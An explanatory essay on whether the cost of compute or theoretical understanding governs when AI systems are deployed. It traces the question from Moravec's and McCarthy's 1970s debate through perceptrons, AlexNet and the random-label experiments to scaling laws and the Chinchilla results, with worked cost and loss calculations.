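# What sets the pace of AI deployment: compute economics or theoretical understanding

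## What has to be in place before an AI system is deployed

AI deployment means making a trained AI system available to people outside the team that built it, at a stated price and volume. Forecasters disagree about what determines when advanced systems will be deployed. Some say it depends on the cost and supply of computing power ("compute") for training and running models. Others say it depends on how well people understand learning and intelligence, and that more chips can't make up for gaps in that understanding.

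*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, takes the economic view that useful compute matters more than any other input. It says that many researchers once expected general AI to come from "the right theories of intelligence", but that impressive results repeatedly came only when computing was cheap enough for simple techniques to work. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk that also leans toward this view, treats the dispute as a question of how much "special sauce" a transformative system needs, meaning how many ideas, beyond larger size and longer training, somebody has to find or copy from the brain. If only a few are needed, developers will work out the details within a few years of having enough compute. But if the system needs about as many as evolution put into us, the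 year in which the compute becomes affordable is of little use to a forecaster.

### Four conditions

A deployment date is easier to argue about in pieces. On the day a system reaches users, four things have to be true:

- Someone knows a method that works.
- The developer can buy the compute to train the model.
- The developer can serve the model (run it to answer requests) at a price and volume that users accept.
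- The developer chooses to release it.

People who hold the economic view emphasize training and serving, while those who hold the theoretical view emphasize the method. Theoretical understanding may also affect release, because a developer may hesitate to release a model whose behaviour it cannot predict. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In these cases, uncertainty about the models changed the terms of release but did not prevent it.

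The conditions also depend on one another. *Transformer math*, a guide for engineers from the open research group EleutherAI, recommends first deciding what serving cost is acceptable, then training the largest model that stays under that cost on as much text as possible. A developer who follows this advice chooses the model's size before training begins, based on the expected cost of serving it.

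### Three senses of "understanding"

The word "understanding" covers three kinds of knowledge that people often confuse. A theory of learning explains mathematically, from first principles, why a training method works and how well. An empirical law is a formula fitted to measurements, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its accuracy at prediction. Engineers can rely on such a law without knowing why it holds, much as sailors used tide tables before Newton explained the tides. Know-how consists of methods that people found by trial and kept because they work, such as a way to filter junk out of the training text or a better way to mark the position of each word.

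Deploying an AI system requires practical know-how, but whether it also requires theoretical understanding is an open question in each case. Even if nobody can explain why a method works, that doesn't show that the lack of an explanation delayed its deployment.

A better algorithm does not always reflect better theory. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by its result. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter defines progress in AI software as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether the saving comes from algorithms or from data. The newsletter suggests that better data probably accounts for most of the saving, and that much of the rest probably comes from a few changes whose benefits increase as training runs grow. If so, "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

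The earlier Epoch AI essay names three sources of algorithmic gains: theoretical insights, ideas that become usable only once hardware is fast enough, and experiments with many candidate methods. The last two consume compute. The essay also argues, more boldly but tentatively, that better hardware drives algorithmic progress. In chess engines, programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, and optimisation with whole-number variables, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. This match would be expected if hardware were driving both contributions, but theoretical insight gives no reason for it. The essay's caution seems right, because a shared cause, such as growing budgets or the speed at which researchers learn from one another, could produce the same match.

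### Measuring compute and capability

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Chips usually multiply and add in one instruction, which some measuring tools count as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, to match how chip specifications normally state peak speed. Mixing the two conventions introduces an error of a factor of two.

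Developers can measure what compute produces by the model's loss, which comes directly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score for the last one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these scores over all tokens, and lower is better.

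Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is 1.54, and the perplexity is 4.6. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, so models rank in the same order on both.

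Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity be used to compare developers. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Under such a rule, developers would agree to let their understanding of AI determine when they release a system, regardless of what chips cost.

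Loss is an incomplete measure, though. Kaplan, chief science officer at the rival developer Anthropic, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Comparisons between companies are harder because developers cut text into tokens differently and test on different data, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes. Loss is most informative for comparing successive models from one developer, before post-training.

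Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year, which puts inputs and methods on one scale. If today's methods reach a given capability with a third of the FLOP that the reference methods needed, a run of 10^25 FLOP using today's methods has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Using a single multiplier assumes the saving is the same for small and large runs. If a method helps more at larger scale, the multiplier is accurate only near the scale where it was measured.

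### What training and serving cost

Two rules of thumb turn a model's size into a bill:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP.
- Serving takes about 2 × active parameters FLOP per token.

Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Epoch AI uses the same training formula for its database of models, counting a piece of text again each time the model trains on it. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so both rules should count only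 the active ones.

The rules leave out the computation that relates each token to the text before it. In the standard design, this adds to the 2 FLOPs per parameter by a fraction roughly equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 12,000, the addition is 1.4% at 2,000 tokens and 100% at 144,000, so the 2-FLOP rule badly undercounts for long documents. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, keeps the factor of six and adds the missing term.

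Training a model with 10^11 parameters, all active, on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A graphics processor (GPU, the usual chip for this work) that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second would need 1.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 4.2 million hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $8 million. A developer with 10,000 such chips would finish in seventeen days.

The speed assumed in the example is a little high. *Transformer Math*, a weak source because it is a set of personal study notes, describes a mixture-of-experts run of 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP that took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. That comes to 3.3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, about a fifth of the chip's peak. EleutherAI reports 1.5 to 1.8 × 10^14 on the older A100, and at the lower figure the earlier example would take 11 million hours.

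Once the model is deployed, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second of one chip's time, which is negligible compared with the training run. But Epoch AI's *trading off compute in training and inference* distinguishes the compute for one inference, a technical property of the model, from the total over the model's lifetime, which also depends on the number of requests. At a billion such answers a day, or 10^12 tokens, serving takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and matches the training run in 30 days. It would keep about 5,800 chips busy around the clock and cost about 28 cents per million tokens. If every parameter is active, serving uses more compute than training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

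These sums cover arithmetic on rented chips when everything goes right. They leave out memory limits on serving speed, failed runs, the experiments that come before a final run, and staff. The $8 million is the price of repeating a known recipe. Finding the recipe can cost far more, and part of that cost is also compute.

### The test: how much later?

All four conditions are necessary, so showing that one of them was necessary doesn't establish that it set the pace of deployment. A better test is to estimate how much later developers would have deployed the system if one input had grown more slowly.

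In the simplest case, the deployment date is the latest of four dates. Suppose a method was known in 2015, training became affordable in 2020, and serving and release followed within months. Deployment would have come no later if the method had not been known until 2018, but it would have slipped by two years if training had not become affordable until 2022.

Compute and better methods can usually substitute for each other, because a better method lowers the compute that a system needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone can afford, affordable compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the requirement threefold a year. The gap shrinks by a factor of twelve each year and closes in ln 1000 ÷ ln 12 = 2.8 years. Halving either the growth of compute (to twofold) or the gain from methods (to 1.5-fold) extends this to 3.9 years, a delay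 of about thirteen months, so neither input sets the date alone. Compute matters more if progress in hardware also drives progress in algorithms. If slower compute growth means fewer experiments, and the gain from methods drops from threefold to twofold as a result, the gap takes 5 years to close, and the delay from slower compute is twice as long.

Powered flight is a useful comparison because an aeroplane needs both a light engine and someone who knows how to shape wings and keep the machine under control. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that people first flew at about the point where engines matched bird muscle on that measure. The essay concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. More power also makes the design problem easier. Leonardo's flying machine would have stayed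 on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger, but with engines like that, somebody would have found a crude design that flew. The graph has gaps because many early engines lack figures, and it slightly understates steam engines because most of those data points use the weight of a whole locomotive.

The engines of the two main rivals fit this story less well. The historian Tom Crouch says in Invention & Technology that the Wright brothers used a crude engine based on ten-year-old technology. They had spent years learning to build a machine that needed little power. Samuel Langley put his effort into an engine with four times the power at about the same weight, and his aircraft crashed on launch in 1903, the year the Wrights flew. The result of the test depends on the span of time considered. Without light engines there would have been no aeroplane in 1903, however good the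 wings were. In the last ten years or so before the flight, somewhat slower improvement in engines might not have delayed the Wrights, but slower work on control would have.

The Wrights had know-how from their own trials and measurements. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) places the start of the mathematical theory in the 1920s and 1930s, when government physicists in the United States worked out how to explain experimental results. (Kutta and Joukowski had calculated the lift on an idealised wing before 1910, but the Wrights did not base their design on that work.) The government physicists then used their theories to improve wing sections in small but important ways, and their 1933 report set the industry standard for decades. Some thirty years after the first flight, the B-17 bomber used the report's results.

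## 1950 to 2019: hardware forecasts, missing ideas and networks that worked unexplained

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford, was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's PDP-10 ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), far too slow even for this small part of vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding that AI needed enormously more speed and memory. His adviser John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

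### A date from the price of computing

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated the brain's computing power and projected the price of computing to forecast the year in which that much computing power would become affordable.

He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations per second, each across a million-pixel image. A PDP-10 took about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He separately estimated, from the number of neurons and how fast they switch, that the whole brain had the computing power of about a million PDP-10s.

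The price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected the new microprocessors to speed this up to a hundredfold fall over the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold. A machine nearly as good as a PDP-10 already cost $1,000 in parts, so a million dollars could buy the parts for a thousand. After a thousandfold fall in price, it would buy parts for a million, putting human equivalence within reach in about 1986.

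That date was badly wrong, partly because the established trend gave only a hundredfold fall in ten years and the rest was a guess. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rebuilt the estimate on the retina, whose function biologists understood fairly well:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so the retina is worth 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
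- The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which makes it worth 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

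The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target. But Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. So his date is a forecast of deployment based on the cost of running a system.

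Even a large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his forecast by only a few years. Moravec says that AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings, which would end around 2016 if power doubles every year, 2024 if it doubles every eighteen months and 2033 if it doubles every two years. If the brain needs ten times more than he thought, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years. His own estimate had risen tenfold, from 10^13 to 10^14, when he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes.

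The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this kind of argument. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI in 2029. He treated software as a separate problem, which he expected researchers to solve largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

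Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,599 with a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations per second. A buyer still needed a program to run on it, and Moravec expected the programs to follow the hardware. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold but AI researchers, with less money per group, kept buying cheaper machines of about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work. Chess researchers had avoided this limit because computer companies lent them their best machines for publicity, and chess programs had improved steadily for forty years.

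This comparison is suggestive, but chess is unusually well suited to brute force because its rules are simple and a program that examines more positions plays better. Even in chess, Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error, along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions examined.

### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy answered the first essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

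He then proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-pixel image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that saw correctly but very slowly. The lack of such a program would suggest that ideas were missing too.

Moravec later replied, in *Ripples and Puddles*, that the claim that hardware was sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. This doesn't really answer McCarthy, since a slow program could work through recorded images. A better reply is that nobody writes a vision program correctly the first time. If each attempt takes two days, a researcher can make fewer than two hundred a year, even with the laboratory's computer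 to himself.

McCarthy conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase, but he kept his main view for three decades. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, or bigger neural nets, would be enough, and answered "No." He put human-level AI at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", because nobody can predict when someone will have a fundamental idea. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

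McCarthy also argued that when a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, as in chess, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. His example was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007. He thought the missing mechanism was the human habit of dividing a position into parts, analysing each part, and then considering how they interact.

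Nine years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Rather than program McCarthy's mechanism, its developers combined a newer method of searching through moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. This took a great deal of compute. McCarthy was right that Go needed new methods, but he overestimated how much of the game people would have to understand first. He also greatly underestimated "bigger neural nets", though the successful ones differed from those of 2004 in more than size. His claim about 1970s computers is harder to assess, because nobody has found the efficient program he supposed was possible.

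### Perceptrons: proofs and a missing training method

Theory did influence what people worked on in neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort inputs into classes. Its output unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. If any set of weights does the task, Rosenblatt's training rule is guaranteed to find one in a finite number of steps.

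For some tasks no such weights exist. One is "exclusive-or", where the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so a and b each exceed t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1. Adding a unit between input and output solves this, because it can suppress the output when both inputs are 1, but nobody had a reliable way to train networks with intermediate layers.

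In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much broader limits. For example, they studied whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, or if the number of active inputs is odd. They proved little about networks with more layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that this extension was "sterile", but they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. The book gained a great reputation but apparently few readers. Minsky remarked that it had much the same role as H. P. Lovecraft's fictional *Necronomicon*, "often cited but never read" (quoted in Liu, *Reading Perceptrons*, 2023).

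According to a common story, the book killed neural network research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed the people involved and found that most had already left:

- A review in 1961 had used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks, and Rosenblatt listed the training of deeper ones among his open problems in 1962.
- Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers, and moved to adaptive antennas in the mid-1960s.
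- The group at Stanford Research Institute switched to other kinds of AI in about 1965 or 1966, as its money ran out and each improvement became harder.

Rosenblatt carried on but could not get money for a large project, and he died in 1971. Olazaran describes the book as the "last push", so the proofs helped to keep people away from a field that researchers were already leaving. Widrow's choice of adaptive antennas also shows what attracted researchers to other fields. He said that his method worked there and "you can prove it mathematically". Ordinary modems later used the same method.

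The missing idea was backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight in a deep network affects the final error. It requires replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth function and then applying the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer. Researchers had published versions of the mathematics by the early 1970s, but it became popular for neural networks only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 what it could do. I think this is the best example in the period for McCarthy's view, even though he did not favour neural networks, because for about twenty years several capable groups lacked an idea that somebody could have worked out on paper.

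### What learning theory promised

Neural networks came back after 1986, but a more general theory soon gave reason to doubt them. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded in Moscow, concerns the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples, so that it does well on those examples but badly on new ones.

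In the simplest version, training picks one model out of N possible models, using n independent examples. For any single model, the training error is like an opinion poll, and with enough examples it lands close to the truth. But training picks the model that looks best, and the more models there are to choose from, the likelier it is that one of them looks good by luck. With 95% probability, the gap is at most

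√[(ln N + ln 40) / 2n]

for every model at once.

With 50,000 training examples, a model with 100 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^3200 possible settings, and the formula limits the gap to 15 percentage points. With 1.65 million parameters, the limit is about 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because error rates can't exceed 100%. A limit that loose fails to rule out overfitting but doesn't predict it. Still, a model flexible enough to fit any chance pattern in the data seemed very likely to do so, and textbooks taught students to expect more errors on new examples once a model grew too large for its data.

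Support vector machines, which Vapnik and colleagues developed at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, suited this theory much better. They separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, and the theory's guarantee depends on that margin instead of the number of parameters. Any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best one overall, whereas neural networks offered neither assurance.

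Down the corridor, Yann LeCun's group was training convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, to read handwritten digits. The two methods' scores on the standard digit test differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. In March 1995 Vapnik and his manager Larry Jackel made two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have clear conditions and bounds explaining why big neural networks worked on large databases. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still be using networks like those of 1995. Both men lost their bets. By then banks had used LeCun's networks to read millions of cheques, so the lack of a theory had not stopped deployment, though it had helped make neural networks unfashionable among researchers for about a decade.

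### AlexNet and its two graphics cards

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) ended that period. It described a network, later known as AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, about fifty for each of the 1.2 million photographs it learned from. The photographs were sorted into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

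Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. The network didn't fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so he split it across both. The convolutional design and backpropagation dated from the 1980s. The newer know-how included a simpler response function, which made training several times faster, and "dropout", which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step to reduce overfitting. According to the paper, every experiment suggested that faster cards and bigger datasets would improve the results.

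### The random-label experiment

AlexNet should have been prone to overfitting. One possible explanation for its success was that its training tricks, or something else about training, kept such networks simple in practice despite their size. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so a network could get them right only by memorising them. They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels.

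One of their networks, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its error on new images was about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same design also reached 100% training accuracy and classified about 86% of new images correctly. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set, but their error on new images rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted about 95% of random labels without retuning.

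*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was damaging. If training confined the network to simple models, the network could not have fitted the random labels, yet its training error was close to zero. Rademacher complexity, a standard theoretical measure, measures how well a class of models can match coin-flip labels. These networks could match them almost perfectly, which again makes the theory's limit on the gap useless, even though the same networks did well on real data.

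Deliberate measures against overfitting didn't account for most of the networks' success either, since turning them on raised accuracy on new images only from about 86% to 89%. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that side effects of the training procedure may still play an important part. The experiment therefore ruled out explanations based only on what a network can fit. An adequate explanation would have to involve the data and the way training selects among the many solutions, and later theory has studied both.

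None of this held up products. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in the same autumn that the paper appeared.

### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht, one of the random-label experimenters. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, producing metallurgy, dyes and glass, but said it had also led people to treat illness with leeches. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing, but not for systems that govern healthcare or public debate. He described an engineer whose training runs collapsed because somebody had changed how the software rounded numbers.

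One of Rahimi's targets was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Almost everyone used it, and the usual explanation was that it kept the distribution of those signals stable. A group at MIT tested this the next year in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. When they added noise that made the signals less stable, the networks still trained about as well. Rahimi was right that people were repeating a poor explanation, although the method itself worked.

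LeCun, by then at Facebook, replied within days that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because a preference for methods with guarantees had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked.

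LeCun has the stronger argument about when a system can be built, since cheque readers, AlexNet and machine translation were all built before anyone could explain why they worked. But his examples don't show that an explanation would have been useless, and Rahimi was mostly talking about reliability, which matters more for releasing a system in a hospital than for building it.

### Compute growth and "The Bitter Lesson"

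In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet onwards. The compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold in a little over five years, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as chips roughly did, it would have grown about sevenfold. It grew faster mainly because developers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. They also had to learn, at some expense, how to spread a training run over many chips. The endpoint, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, was unusually large for its time, so the trend for typical large systems was slower.

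Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, he wrote. It helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. The two methods that scale in this way are search and learning. He gave four examples:

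- In chess, deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game.
- In Go, search and learning from self-play did the same twenty years later.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on human knowledge even less.
- In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

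These examples are evidence against relying on knowledge of the subject matter, such as chess strategy or phonetics, but they are much weaker evidence against the theory of learning. The statistical models that prevailed in speech recognition were mathematically well understood, so people who cite the essay against theory in general are overextending its argument.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks to identify an object wherever it appeared in a picture, chose each network's architecture and prepared the enormous labelled datasets. He added that chips were improving more slowly and that large training runs consumed far more power than a brain, so relying on more computation might become unaffordable.

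Brooks is right about convolution, which Sutton's essay names as one of the few built-in ideas that survived. But convolution is very general and, unlike a hand-written edge detector, becomes more useful as the network and the dataset grow. Brooks's warning about cost depended on how much developers would spend, and OpenAI's figures already suggested that they would spend a lot.

### Whether know-how waited for cheap trials

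If the essayist Gwern Branwen is right in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, most of these ideas depended on compute after all. He argues that with the right techniques, somebody could have built impressive networks years earlier on existing supercomputers. But finding those techniques required many failed prototypes, and nobody would pay for failures on a supercomputer, so the techniques arrived when trials became nearly free. General methods also do worst at small scale, where methods built on hand-coded knowledge do better, so they looked useless for decades and got little money. He even says that having backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

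In a discussion of an essay on *the perceptron controversy*, one commenter estimates that TD-Gammon, a neural network that played backgammon very well in the early 1990s, took 2 × 10^13 operations to train. The commenter concludes that $10,000 of hardware could have done this in a day in 1970, but that price is far too low. Moravec's PDP-10 cost around a million dollars and ran at about one million instructions per second. Even at one operation per instruction, it would have needed 2 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly eight months, to train the network once. Special-purpose circuits might have cut that to a day or two, as the same commenter suggests, but they would have been awkward to rebuild each time the method changed. Having backpropagation in 1965 would therefore probably have brought small demonstrations forward but barely hastened large successes.

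The later period fits the argument even better. By OpenAI's estimate, AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about six million dollars and ran at over 10^13 operations per second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken fourteen hours. Real efficiency would have been lower, but a few days on an existing machine would have been enough, eight years before the contest. In 2004 nobody had the method, the data, or a reason to lend a six-million-dollar computer to people looking for the method. The data was a separate obstacle, because ImageNet's creators released it only in 2009, after paying thousands of people online to label photographs.

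In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, directly tested how much know-how alone could improve an early network. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and added later techniques, including dropout, without enlarging the network or its dataset. Errors fell by about 60%. Training took several times more passes over the data, which would have extended LeCun's three days to roughly ten, so a laboratory in 1989 could have managed it. But researchers at the time didn't know which techniques to try, and at ten days per attempt they would have been slow to find out.

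Gwern's argument is weakest on backpropagation, where Widrow's group ran trials for years and failed because it lacked some calculus. The argument is also hard to refute, since almost any idea that came late can be said to have been waiting for cheaper experiments. But it explains why networks improved so suddenly. If graphics cards had cost ten times as much in 2012, AlexNet would have needed about $10,000 of hardware, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The hardware had been affordable for some years before a graduate student with two gaming cards persuaded most researchers that it was worth buying.

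## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws and forecasts computed from spending

Krizhevsky's team could see that AlexNet would improve with faster cards and more data, but could not tell by how much. In January 2020, researchers from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text.

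The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of an input multiplied the loss by the same factor. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. With the best split between model size and data, ten times the compute cut it by 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The network's design mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few per cent. Forecasters could therefore work from the budget and ignore most of the design.

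The same measurements suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers favored model size even more heavily. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and a model from Nvidia and Microsoft had 530 billion in 2021, while training data stayed near 300 billion tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed that its own trends could not continue indefinitely. If training data grows as slowly with compute as those trends prescribe, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two curves crossed at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which the paper described as many orders of magnitude away. Within two years DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

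### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule. They worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models, many of them larger than OpenAI's. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

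where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test the rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives these losses:

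| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla loses 0.031 by being smaller and gains 0.088 from the extra text. The real model also did better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and two large models are a small sample.

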